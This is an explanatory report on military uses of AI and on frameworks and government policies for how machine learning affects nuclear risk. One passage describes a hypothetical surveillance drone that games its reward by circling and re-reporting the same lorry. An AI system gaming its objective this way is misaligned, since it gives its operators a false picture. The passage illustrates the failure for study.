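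More than 1.7 million of the department's roughly three million personnel had used it by then, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported heavier use in September. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, noted in July that users had also set up more than 100,000 custom agents, which are models with standing instructions for a recurring task.

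Most of the known uses are office work. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users liked the portal for memos, slides and award recommendations, but that some doubted it could do much more. By June, officials were using it for reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). The Pentagon also recommends it for planning, policy and supply work.

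These models sometimes make false statements in fluent prose. To reduce such errors, the Gemini version retrieves relevant passages from stored Google search results and gives them to the model along with the question. Some service members objected that this could bring unreliable web content into military documents. User numbers don't measure how often the drafts are wrong or how often anyone checks them.

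### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The portal does not include Claude, the Anthropic model that the Pentagon combined with Maven. Talks about adding it broke down in September 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

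Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military must make operational decisions but argues that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon is concerned that a supplier which builds limits into a model could cause it to stop working during an operation. In March 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon while such a designation stands.

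In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. The majority did not dispute the San Francisco ruling but held that the Washington case depended on what Anthropic does, regardless of its motives, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Washington ruling keeps Claude out of Pentagon work but not out of the rest of the federal government.

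Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreign suppliers into one that could reach any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December. The Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

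The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what the limits are. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's court filing lists only the two restrictions. Claude's use in the Iran campaign is hard to reconcile with a general ban on battlefield applications, although Michael may have meant an older version of the terms.

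OpenAI, one of the companies that replaced Anthropic, has similar limits on paper. It says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more to let the military decide how to apply those limits, but neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI has published the full contracts. The dispute has little bearing on drones like those at Zaporizhzhia, because their vision software is small and does not need a large language model.

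### Finding and patching software flaws

Armed forces depend on software that contains flaws, some of which let an intruder read data or take control. A language model can look for these flaws by reading the source code, suggesting where the code might fail and running a test to check. It can then draft a repair. Engineers who know the system confirm that each flaw is real, decide which to fix first and make sure the repairs break nothing else.

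In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that ended in August 2025, the finalists' automated systems found 54 software flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. Models have since found flaws in software in daily use. Participants in a pilot of Anthropic's cyber model, Claude Mythos, reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the participants have fixed.

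Booz Allen, a large defence contractor, said that one analyst using an early version reviewed eight working systems in 12 days. Such a review used to take a larger team several months. The systems comprised 138 code repositories, or more than 11 a day, so the analyst must have relied on the model to decide which code to examine closely. Anthropic expects checking reported flaws to become the bottleneck and advises agencies to assign more staff to it.

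In May, Michael treated Mythos as separate from the supply chain dispute because it can find and patch software flaws. Anthropic has since opened the latest version to approved security teams across the US public sector. Attackers can use the same ability to find flaws and break in before owners install a patch. Armed forces publish much less about the flaws they keep for their own operations.

### Predicting when equipment will fail

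Predictive maintenance means replacing a part when data suggest that it is about to fail, rather than after it breaks or after a fixed number of hours, as mechanics traditionally do. A model uses repair records and sensor readings, such as an engine's temperature and vibration, to learn which patterns came before past failures and estimate the chance that a given part will fail soon. A maintenance officer then decides whether to ground the aircraft and order the part.

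Suppose a fleet has 1,000 fuel pumps, of which 20 will fail in the next month. If a model flags 50 pumps and 15 of those would have failed, mechanics who replace all 50 prevent 15 breakdowns, remove 35 sound pumps and miss five failures. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of a pump and how much harm a breakdown in flight would do. Pump failures, unlike nuclear attacks, are common, and engineers can use data from each one to improve the model.

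The US Air Force made a system called PANDA its standard tool for predictive maintenance in 2023. In December 2022, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the US military services had made limited progress on predictive maintenance in the twenty years since the Pentagon adopted it as policy, and that they did not consistently track its results.

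Other logistics software is spreading through Maven. Cameron Stanley, who oversees Maven at the Pentagon, said it has already replaced six to ten older data systems. The Pentagon is also trying out AI for drafting contracts. Stanley told Defense One that about 90 per cent of the wording in such contracts is standard, and that people would stay involved.

### China, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and India

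Russia is the easiest of these countries to study from outside, because Ukraine recovers its drones. More than half of the 705 AI-related components that Bondar identified in them came from companies headquartered in the United States. Russia adapts openly available language models, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military use instead of competing to build the largest ones.

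No comparable wreckage exists for China, so outsiders depend more on research papers, procurement notices and displays. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama into a tool for intelligence work called ChatBIT. This shows interest and technical ability, but not that military units use the tool. In 2020, a state-owned electronics company released video of a demonstration in which a lorry launched a swarm of small attack drones.

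In May 2025, the British Army tested Asgard, a network linking sensors, targeting software and strike drones, during an exercise in Estonia. In its defence review the following month, the government promised a "digital targeting web" for all the services by 2027. France set up a defence AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024, and in January 2026 announced an agreement giving its forces access to models from the French company Mistral.

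Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni said in October 2025 that the Indian army had used AI to combine intelligence and sensor data during that May's four-day conflict between India and Pakistan, both of which have nuclear weapons. The claim comes from the army itself, and there is no public evidence of how much the software affected its decisions.

### How far each use has come

| Use | Maturity in late 2026 | Main public evidence |
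|---|---|---|
| Target lists | Fielded in combat by the United States and Israel | Official statements, investigations of strikes |
| Terminal guidance of drones | Fielded at scale by Russia; growing quickly in Ukraine | Recovered drones, Ukrainian trials |
| Navigation by terrain images | Fielded on some Russian drones | Recovered drones |
| Drones that choose their own targets | Limited combat use by Russia; Ukrainian tests | Ukrainian forensic work, officials' statements |
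| Swarms that divide up tasks | Demonstrations and announcements | Manufacturers' presentations |
| Language models for staff work | Fielded across the Pentagon | User counts, but little on quality |
| Finding software flaws | In use by US agencies and contractors | Participants' own reports |
| Predictive maintenance | Fielded in part by the US services | Official programmes, a 2022 audit |

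## Sorting the risks by their distance from nuclear weapons

Maven and the guidance on a Molniya drone both run outside nuclear forces. Analysts comparing such software with software inside those forces usually start with where it runs. In their 2025 paper for SIPRI, Chernavskikh and Palayer name three places where AI could raise the risk of nuclear escalation. The first is NC3, including early warning, targeting and decisions on nuclear use. The second is delivery vehicles for nuclear weapons, such as Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously. The third is non-nuclear military systems, the paper's main subject.

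Machine learning has a direct nuclear effect when its use in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or in a vehicle that delivers nuclear weapons changes nuclear risk. The effect is indirect when machine learning used anywhere else changes that risk through conventional fighting, threats to nuclear forces, shared networks or false information.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green used nearly the same categories six years earlier in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). They cover early warning and command, then nuclear launch platforms and delivery vehicles, then conventional systems. A launch platform is a submarine, aircraft or mobile launcher. A delivery vehicle is the bomb, missile or torpedo that carries the warhead to its target and does not come back. Horowitz and his colleagues separate the two because missiles have always flown without a crew, but a crewless bomber on patrol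 would leave nobody on board in physical control of a nuclear weapon. Most other writers, including Chernavskikh and Palayer, put both under delivery.

Horowitz and his co-authors also use the words "direct" and "indirect", but only to divide conventional systems. In their usage, a drone that hunts missile submarines has a direct effect because its target is nuclear. An army that gains a large conventional advantage from robots has an indirect effect, because a weaker opponent may rely more on nuclear weapons. Under the definitions above, both effects are indirect, since neither the drone nor the robots belong to a nuclear force.

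SIPRI's categories have also changed. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), published four months after the first paper, divides the subject into NC3, the nuclear balance (including whether second-strike forces would survive) and AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons. It has no separate category for delivery vehicles, and it moves submarine detection from the non-nuclear category to the nuclear balance. Chernavskikh is an author of both publications, so the change probably reflects a different purpose rather than a disagreement. Su and colleagues sort by what governments worry about, and a government worried about its submarines has little reason to care whether the drone hunting them is classified as nuclear.

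### First-order and higher-order effects

Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, use different names for a similar division. First-order effects come from technology inside nuclear command and delivery systems. Higher-order effects come from technology in more peripheral systems, such as satellites that relay messages and images, simulators for testing war plans, and the networks that bring news to officials. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, add electrical grids and the computers used to access intelligence to this list.

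Avin and Amadae expect machine learning to reach peripheral systems before core nuclear ones. Armed forces know that the core systems are targets, so they have secured them better and hesitate to add software that nobody can fully inspect. They have fewer such doubts about a relay satellite or a logistics database. Yet when such a system serves both nuclear and conventional forces, its owners often do not think of it as nuclear and give it less security scrutiny. Software that is hard to inspect may therefore end up in the systems that receive less scrutiny. Maven's growth to more than 100,000 users fits this expectation, but armed forces publish too little about their nuclear networks for a fair comparison.

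Some higher-order risks are weaknesses that a state creates in its own systems. For example, an attacker can craft an input that reliably makes a trained model give the wrong answer, and in 2019 researchers had no robust defence. Other risks come from an opponent that uses machine learning as a weapon. The opponent might use it to search the code of nuclear systems for flaws, or to run an influence campaign to weaken a rival's deterrent. Such a campaign could send stories about nuclear accidents to cautious voters, complaints about cost to voters who want a smaller state, and offers of other jobs to young people considering a career in the nuclear forces.

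Both kinds of attack date from the Cold War. Machine learning makes them cheaper, faster and harder to trace, which Avin and Amadae think could make some attacks feasible for the first time. They concede that it is hard to see how hacking one peripheral system would lead to an unauthorised launch. This only partly weakens the case for worrying about peripheral systems, because a leader with bad information could also start a war with a fully authorised launch.

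Their advice depends on how close a use is to nuclear weapons. They want no machine learning in nuclear decision procedures, in NC3 or in the sensors that serve nuclear forces. They would allow it in conventional surveillance after a risk assessment, with one exception: "If entangled, treat as nuclear". Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share satellites, networks, bases or missiles.

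### Sorting by the cause of harm

*AI and International Security*, Puscas's 2023 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), sorts risks mainly by what goes wrong rather than by location. Safety risks are unintended failures, including brittleness and badly specified goals. For example, a drone rewarded for each military lorry it detects may learn to circle a small area and report the same lorry repeatedly, which earns a high score but gives the army almost no information.

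Cybersecurity risks come from deliberate attacks on the software. An attacker can copy a model or extract details of its training data, corrupt what it learns or how it responds, or disable it when its owners need it. Human–machine interaction risks arise when people misuse software that may be working as designed. The best known is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

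Puscas then sorts the consequences for global security into miscalculation, escalation and the proliferation of weapons. Nuclear risks are one topic under escalation. In one of her scenarios, a surveillance drone's navigation software fails over a confusing landscape of lakes, mountains and villages, and the drone strays into a neighbour's airspace when tensions are high. This safety failure could lead to escalation even though the drone has no connection to nuclear weapons.

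Her report is meant to prepare for confidence-building measures, which states use to reduce mistrust of one another, so it makes sense to sort the risks by cause. A shared standard for testing software, for example, could prevent malfunctions in both drones and missile-warning systems. But sorting by cause puts both malfunctions under the same heading, which gives readers little help in judging how close either comes to a nuclear launch.

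### Location against cause

Maas and colleagues nearly combine the two approaches. They describe AI "in, around, and against" NC3 and set out six scenarios: automated nuclear decisions, leaders under time pressure, AI in peripheral systems, polluted information, cyber attacks on NC3, and wider effects on strategic stability. They connect these to four routes of escalation. Three resemble the deliberate, inadvertent and accidental kinds already described, and the fourth is catalytic escalation, in which a third party sets off a nuclear war between two others. But their list of scenarios mixes locations with causes. Time pressure, for example, can affect leaders whether or not the software that creates it is inside NC3.

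A grid can separate each risk's location from its cause. Three of its columns follow Puscas's causes, and the last covers harm that can occur without a software fault. The entries are hypothetical.

| Where the software runs | Malfunction | Attack | Human overreliance | Opponent's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC3 | A warning model reports missiles that do not exist | An intruder corrupts the data that engineers use to train a warning model | Officers pass on a model's alert without checking it | A rival believes that machines can now order a launch and puts its own forces on alert |
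| Nuclear delivery vehicles | A nuclear-armed drone loses its way and crosses a border | A hacker takes control of a crewless bomber | Commanders launch a torpedo early because they trust its software to obey a recall order | A rival mistakes a crewless bomber's patrol for the start of an attack |
| Anywhere else | A targeting model labels a nuclear missile launcher as a conventional one | A third country hacks an army's drones and sends them at a nuclear base | Staff approve a strike from a machine-made list without checking what the building is | A rival fears that drones will find its submarines and lets field commanders launch on their own authority |

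The "attack" column has to cover attacks that use machine learning as well as attacks on machine learning systems. Puscas's cybersecurity category includes only attacks on AI systems, so it would leave out the use of a model to search for flaws in a satellite's software. Avin and Amadae treat that kind of use as one of their two main categories.

The risks in the last column can arise even if the software works perfectly or does not exist yet. Horowitz and colleagues point out that leaders who think automation threatens their deterrent may raise alert levels or delegate launch authority, whether or not they are right. Better testing would not reduce this risk and might increase it, since leaders would have more reason to fear a submarine-hunting drone that had passed its trials.

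Each cause can lead to more than one kind of escalation. A hacked drone could start a catalytic war if the hacker is a third party, or cause inadvertent escalation if the hacker is one of the two rivals and misjudges the other's threshold. A false alarm from a warning model is an accident, but a leader who responds to it with a launch makes a deliberate choice based on bad information. The grid is therefore more useful for deciding where to put safeguards than for predicting how a war would begin.

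### A sorting test

Three questions are enough to place most systems:

1. Does a state rely on the software to detect a nuclear attack, decide on a response or send orders to nuclear forces? If so, the effect is direct.
2. If not, does the software run on a vehicle that can carry a nuclear weapon? If so, the effect is again direct.
3. If not, is there a plausible path from the software to a change in the chance of nuclear use? If there is, the effect is indirect. If there is none, the software does not belong in the classification.

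The "trusted computing base", a concept Avin and Amadae take from computer security, helps to classify borderline systems. It is the set of components that must work for a system to remain secure. For nuclear deterrence, Avin and Amadae include every system whose failure could stop authorised people from detecting a threat or launching a response, or could let unauthorised people launch. Software that manages the public electricity grid is therefore included if a command post depends on the grid, but not if the post has its own generators and can do its job without it.

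A **missile-warning classifier** checks infrared images for missiles and sends its results to a warning centre. Officers use it to detect attacks, so the answer to the first question is yes and the effect is direct, even if they must confirm every alert.

Maven, a conventional targeting tool, ran outside NC3 when US forces used it over Iran, and it was not part of a nuclear delivery vehicle. But in a war with a nuclear-armed state, it could put a missile base or a command bunker on a target list, so its effect on nuclear risk would be indirect. If Strategic Command used the same software to plan nuclear strikes, the effect would be direct, because Chernavskikh and Palayer's scheme counts nuclear targeting as part of NC3. Since the same code could serve both purposes, each use of the product has to be classified separately.

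A drone that hunts nuclear-armed submarines has an indirect effect on nuclear risk, because it carries no nuclear weapons and its owner does not rely on it for nuclear warning or command. Maas and colleagues note that such drones could be destabilising even if a navy used them only to watch, since the other side might take them for scouts ahead of a first strike. The same technique would have a direct effect if the submarine used it to recognise the drone by its sound, because the model would then be running on a nuclear delivery vehicle.

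**Maintenance software for missiles.** How close this software is to nuclear weapons depends on who uses its output. If mechanics use a predictive-maintenance model on a depot computer to order spares for nuclear missiles, the model is neither on the missiles nor in the chain of command, so its effect is indirect and usually small. Puscas gives a comparable example from conventional forces, in which faulty maintenance software could merely ground a fighter jet, or could let it fail during a bombing exercise and kill someone.

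The effect becomes direct if the same predictions go into the reports commanders use to check how many missiles are ready, because software that tracks the readiness of forces is part of NC3. If the model wrongly marks 30 of a state's 100 missiles as unreliable, the state's leaders may think their second-strike capability is weaker than it is, which would give them a stronger reason to launch early in a crisis. The opposite error would leave them overconfident in missiles that might not work.

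A forged video that makes a president appear to announce an attack could affect nuclear risk only indirectly, if an official believes it or has to act before anyone can check it. The generative model used to make it, software that produces new images or sound, is outside every nuclear force and may run on a private computer in a country with no nuclear weapons. Strictly, the video does not fit SIPRI's third category, since its maker need not use a military system. It does fit Avin and Amadae's periphery, which extends to news and public opinion. If a warning centre used another model to scan news footage for signs of war, and that model classified the video as genuine, the forgery would have an indirect effect and the scanning model would have a direct one.

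### Cases that resist sorting

For a warning satellite that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, the answer to the first question is both yes and no. The United States has early-warning satellites that detect non-nuclear as well as nuclear attacks and can trigger missile defences. An image classifier on such a satellite might report short-range rockets in regional wars for years before it detected a long-range missile. Its effect is still direct, because the state relies on it for nuclear warning, however rarely. Avin and Amadae's rule for entangled systems leads to the same answer.

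The drawback is that the direct category can grow very large. If it includes a shared satellite, perhaps it should also include the software that schedules the satellite's repairs, and then the contractor's network that delivers the updates. The category could be limited to the trusted computing base, but outsiders rarely know enough about backups to tell where that ends. The limit would also differ by country. According to Maas and colleagues, British NC3 supports no conventional operations, so shared satellites should be a much rarer problem there than in the United States.

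Governments define NC3 differently. Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of command-and-control systems, while the American definition covers infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision-making and the direction and management of forces. An American could therefore count a model in a radar station as part of NC3, while a Chinese counterpart might not. A promise by both governments about "AI in NC3" would then cover different systems in each country.

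Dual-capable weapons raise a similar problem under the second question. Russia's Iskander system fires missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads, and the United States uses nuclear-capable stealth bombers for conventional strikes on ships. The question is worded to include any vehicle that *can* carry a nuclear weapon, because an opponent cannot see what is on board. This wording puts some wholly conventional missions in the direct category.

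In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which Su and colleagues describe as having AI-based guidance, at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan's judgement was the one that mattered for escalation, but only India knew what the missile carried and could have immediately classified its software by distance from nuclear weapons.

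A cyber tool can run entirely outside NC3 and still damage it. Horowitz and colleagues worry that an autonomous tool sent into an ordinary military network might "stumble into" a strategic one. The answer to the first two questions is no for such a tool, so its effect is classed as indirect, but officers who lost their displays would be unlikely to consider it remote from their nuclear forces. It therefore makes sense to record both where the tool runs and where the damage occurs.

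The label should still depend on where the software is, because that shows who can remove the risk. A government can keep machine learning out of its own warning centres without asking anyone. It can harden those centres against an opponent's cyber tool, but it cannot stop the opponent from building one. Avin and Amadae therefore recommend unilateral rules for a state's own nuclear systems and agreed restraint in attacking other states' systems. The match between label and control is imperfect, since a conventional targeting tool has an indirect effect but is still under its owner's control.

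### Direct does not mean more dangerous

The grid's labels describe how close each use of machine learning is to nuclear weapons, so reading it from top to bottom doesn't rank the uses by risk. NC3 isn't necessarily the worst place for machine learning, because a use close to the weapons can have many safeguards. If a warning model raises a false alarm, other sensors, the warning teams and a leader with every reason to doubt it can still keep it from leading to a launch. A conventional strike on the wrong bunker may have fewer checks in its way, and it can't be undone.

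The labels "direct" and "indirect" also don't show whether an effect makes nuclear war more or less likely. Horowitz and colleagues expect some automation inside nuclear operations to reduce accidents and give leaders more time, which would lower the risk directly. Better processing of surveillance data outside those operations might lower it indirectly by reassuring a government that no surprise attack is coming.

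A real incident can also span more than one row. Suppose a targeting model in a conventional war mistakes a missile-warning radar for an air defence radar, and aircraft destroy it. The other side's warning software now has one fewer sensor and receives data unlike anything in its training, so it raises a false alarm. The chain starts with an indirect effect and ends with a direct one. Puscas likewise describes the causes of risk as interrelated and mutually reinforcing.

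Whether the direct or the indirect risk is larger can depend on a single failure rate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a warning model produces one serious false alarm a year, and the checks after it fail once in 100,000 alarms. The direct risk of a nuclear launch is then one in 100,000 a year. Now suppose that nuclear-armed states fight a war once a century, and that targeting software helps choose 10,000 targets in it, fewer than US forces struck in Iran in 38 days. If one target in 1,000 turns out to be part of the enemy's nuclear forces, and one in 1,000 of those strikes brings a nuclear response, the indirect risk is about one in 100 per war, or one in 10,000 a year, which is ten times the direct risk. But if the checks on the warning model fail once in 1,000 alarms, the direct risk is one in 1,000 a year, ten times the indirect risk. No state has published figures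 that would show which failure rate is closer to the truth.

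## What governments and armed forces have said officially

Researchers devised the division into direct and indirect nuclear effects, and no nuclear-armed state appears to publish a similar scheme. Official documents deal mainly with human control, which requires that people, not machines, make specified decisions. States differ on which decisions these are, and some promises apply only to the few minutes when a leader decides whether to launch.

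### How officials sort the risks

The British defence and foreign ministries commissioned a framework of strategic risks from the research institute RAND Europe in March 2024. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024) divides the effects of military AI into national and international ones. National effects are those on a country's raw strengths, such as its economy and armed forces, and on its ability to turn those strengths into results. The paper sorts international effects by type of actor and by type of conflict, from peacetime alliances to nuclear war.

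They then rate ten priority issues by how much harm each could do. A "significant" issue could put a country at a disadvantage in competition short of war, a "severe" issue could do so in a conventional war, and a "catastrophic" issue could threaten the country's existence. The ten issues include nuclear weapons, escalation, and the balance between attack and defence.

This framework classifies uses by where the harm would fall, so one heading can include both direct and indirect effects. A missile-warning model and a drone that hunts submarines would probably both come under the nuclear heading, though only the warning model has a direct effect. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, could come under lethality, escalation and the balance between attack and defence at once. The framework may help a ministry decide which risks to worry about, but it gives the head of a warning centre little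 guidance on which software to exclude.

The British government released RAND's study in October 2024 as an independent report, so it is not a statement of British policy. RAND completed the study in about a month, drawing on interviews with 54 officials and outside experts. In it, Black and colleagues call deep uncertainty about AI's effects one of their most important findings.

Pakistan has come closer to the researchers' division of risks into direct and indirect. In a submission to the UN on military AI, it listed three strategic risks involving nuclear weapons. One is direct, the use of AI inside NC3. The other two are indirect. Relying on decision-support systems and autonomous weapons in a conventional war between nuclear-armed states could make the fighting hard to contain, and AI surveillance could give a government false confidence that it could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces.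 The submission does not use the words "direct" and "indirect", and it leaves out nuclear delivery vehicles.

Pakistan's list also reflects its strategic position, since it faces a larger conventional army in India and has reason to fear for the survival of its arsenal. In another UN statement, Pakistan complained that one nuclear-armed state had already used autonomous loitering munitions and fast dual-capable missiles against another, evidently referring to India's strikes of May 2025.

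### American policy and law

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised that a person would stay "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, a former US official, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Pentagon staff found the idea odd when he suggested such a promise at the White House in 2021. He thinks it got into the review partly because they had bigger concerns.

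McGuire insists that nobody meant to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where he expects it to greatly benefit early warning. He reads the sentence as allowing the Pentagon to use a learned model to detect missiles as long as a person remains involved. The sentence does not specify how involved that person must be, so an officer with three minutes to approve a model's alert would technically be in the loop.

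In October 2024, the Biden White House issued a framework that forbade national security agencies to use AI in ways that remove people from actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The framework's standing under President Trump is unclear.

In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, the US Congress stated as policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". This principle covers the final steps, where crews authenticate an order and launch, so it would not prevent a model from raising the alert that led to the order.

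On 31 October 2025, a French diplomat told the UN that France, the United Kingdom and the United States were repeating their commitment to human control over all actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use. This statement, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), is the best evidence that the broader promise has survived the change of US president. The United States has a narrower principle in law, but the broader one is declared policy, which a president could drop without asking Congress.

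### Deciding, informing and executing

The three governments first used this wording in July 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. *Advancing governance at the nexus of artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) traces the wording's later history.

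In February 2023, the United States drafted a political declaration on military AI for other countries to endorse, which included a clause on keeping human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It dropped the clause before launching the declaration that November, because talks with allies had suggested that the subject needed much more discussion. A year later, 58 states had endorsed the declaration. The clause's wording returned in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from an international summit on responsible military AI. More than 60 countries supported the blueprint, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan. China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint.

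In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not mention the steps that inform that decision or carry it out. Pranay Vaddi, then the White House's senior arms control official, told ChinaTalk that he would not call this an agreement, only a sentence that appeared in both governments' accounts of a meeting. He still considers it an achievement, and McGuire points out that China seldom commits to anything on nuclear policy.

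In Bruce Blair's timeline for a US launch, the US-Chinese sentence covers about minute 10 to minute 17.5, when the president deliberates and chooses. The wider wording also covers the first satellite data in minute 1, the warning teams' report in minute 4 and the president's briefing in minute 9, if those steps are "critical" to informing the decision. It also covers the transmission of the order and the crews' response after the decision.

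If a language model wrote the president's briefing and no officer checked it, the United States would still keep its promise with China, because the president would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but it would break the promise it shares with Britain and France. Software that removes clutter from radar data before anyone sees it is harder to judge. It can hide a real missile or leave a false one on the screen, but a government could plausibly describe it as routine processing.

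The narrow wording does have one advantage, because China and the United States define NC3 differently but are much less likely to disagree about what a decision to launch is.

The 2022 joint paper also calls for procedures that give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider their options. This clause does not mention AI, but it addresses a risk that the promises of human control do not cover, since a president who has two minutes to react to a machine's advice is still making the decision.

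### India, Russia and Pakistan

India has made a promise similar to the US-Chinese one. India's delegate told the UN that people would make any decision to use nuclear weapons (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Manish Tewari, a member of India's parliament, repeated this principle at the UN on 19 October 2026 (News India Times, 2026). He conceded that AI in nuclear command raises real questions but did not extend the principle to missile warning or intelligence.

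Russia does not appear to have made a comparable pledge about AI, though a US official publicly urged both Russia and China to do so in May 2024. Russia's nuclear doctrine reserves the decision on nuclear use to its president, but that provision does not specify which software may advise the president or carry out the order.

Pakistan has gone further than India in its official positions. By endorsing the 2024 blueprint, it accepted the wording on human control in informing and executing decisions on nuclear weapons use. In its UN submission, Pakistan also proposed a ban on using AI to manipulate data in NC3 systems or to target them, and restraint on AI capabilities that could initiate pre-emptive strikes. These are proposals for negotiation, so Pakistan has not bound itself to either.

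### The UN resolution on nuclear command

The UN General Assembly first took up AI in nuclear command in late 2025, when Mexico and five other countries without nuclear weapons proposed a resolution. The assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that people keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons.

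The resolution also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm and implement the principle that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. In UN usage, "nuclear-weapon states" normally means only the five that the NPT recognises, so this request may not apply to India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. The opening demand is not limited to those five. A further paragraph calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.

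The assembly demanded control over NC3 systems as a whole, which went further than both the US-Chinese and the British-French wording. The demand would cover a learned warning model whether or not anyone considered the model critical to a decision. But "oversight" of a system is a loose standard, since an operator who can switch off a network might meet it without examining any particular output.

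The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), six voted against (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea) and three abstained (China, India and Pakistan). The other votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

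France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The objection has merit, because the text mentions only benefits for disarmament, such as checking that states have given up weapons, and not better missile warning. India told the United Nations committee that AI might improve nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could have better explained how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

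According to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), Russia objected on procedural grounds, considering a General Assembly debate premature before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed the subject among themselves. Pakistan abstained for almost the opposite of the Western reason, arguing that the text missed the risks outside NC3 and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their systems and how much they disclose.

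Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the opponents wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. This seems plausible for the three Western governments, which voted against a demand for human control and restated their own promise of it in the same speech. They may also have feared that "control and oversight" over whole systems would expose more of their networks to outside questions than their own wording does.

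The United States also objects more broadly to UN rules on military AI. On the same day, the assembly adopted a companion resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States had voted for a similar text in 2024 but opposed this one, warning that it could lead to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology.

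### What followed in 2026

The NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In June, governments and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva for three days under the companion resolution. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls this the first gathering on the subject under UN auspices. It was an informal exchange of views, and the General Assembly had not asked participants to negotiate rules.

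Resolution 80/23 also put AI in nuclear command on the agenda of the assembly's next session, which began in September 2026. Tewari gave India's statement at that session. It is unclear whether the session will produce a second resolution.

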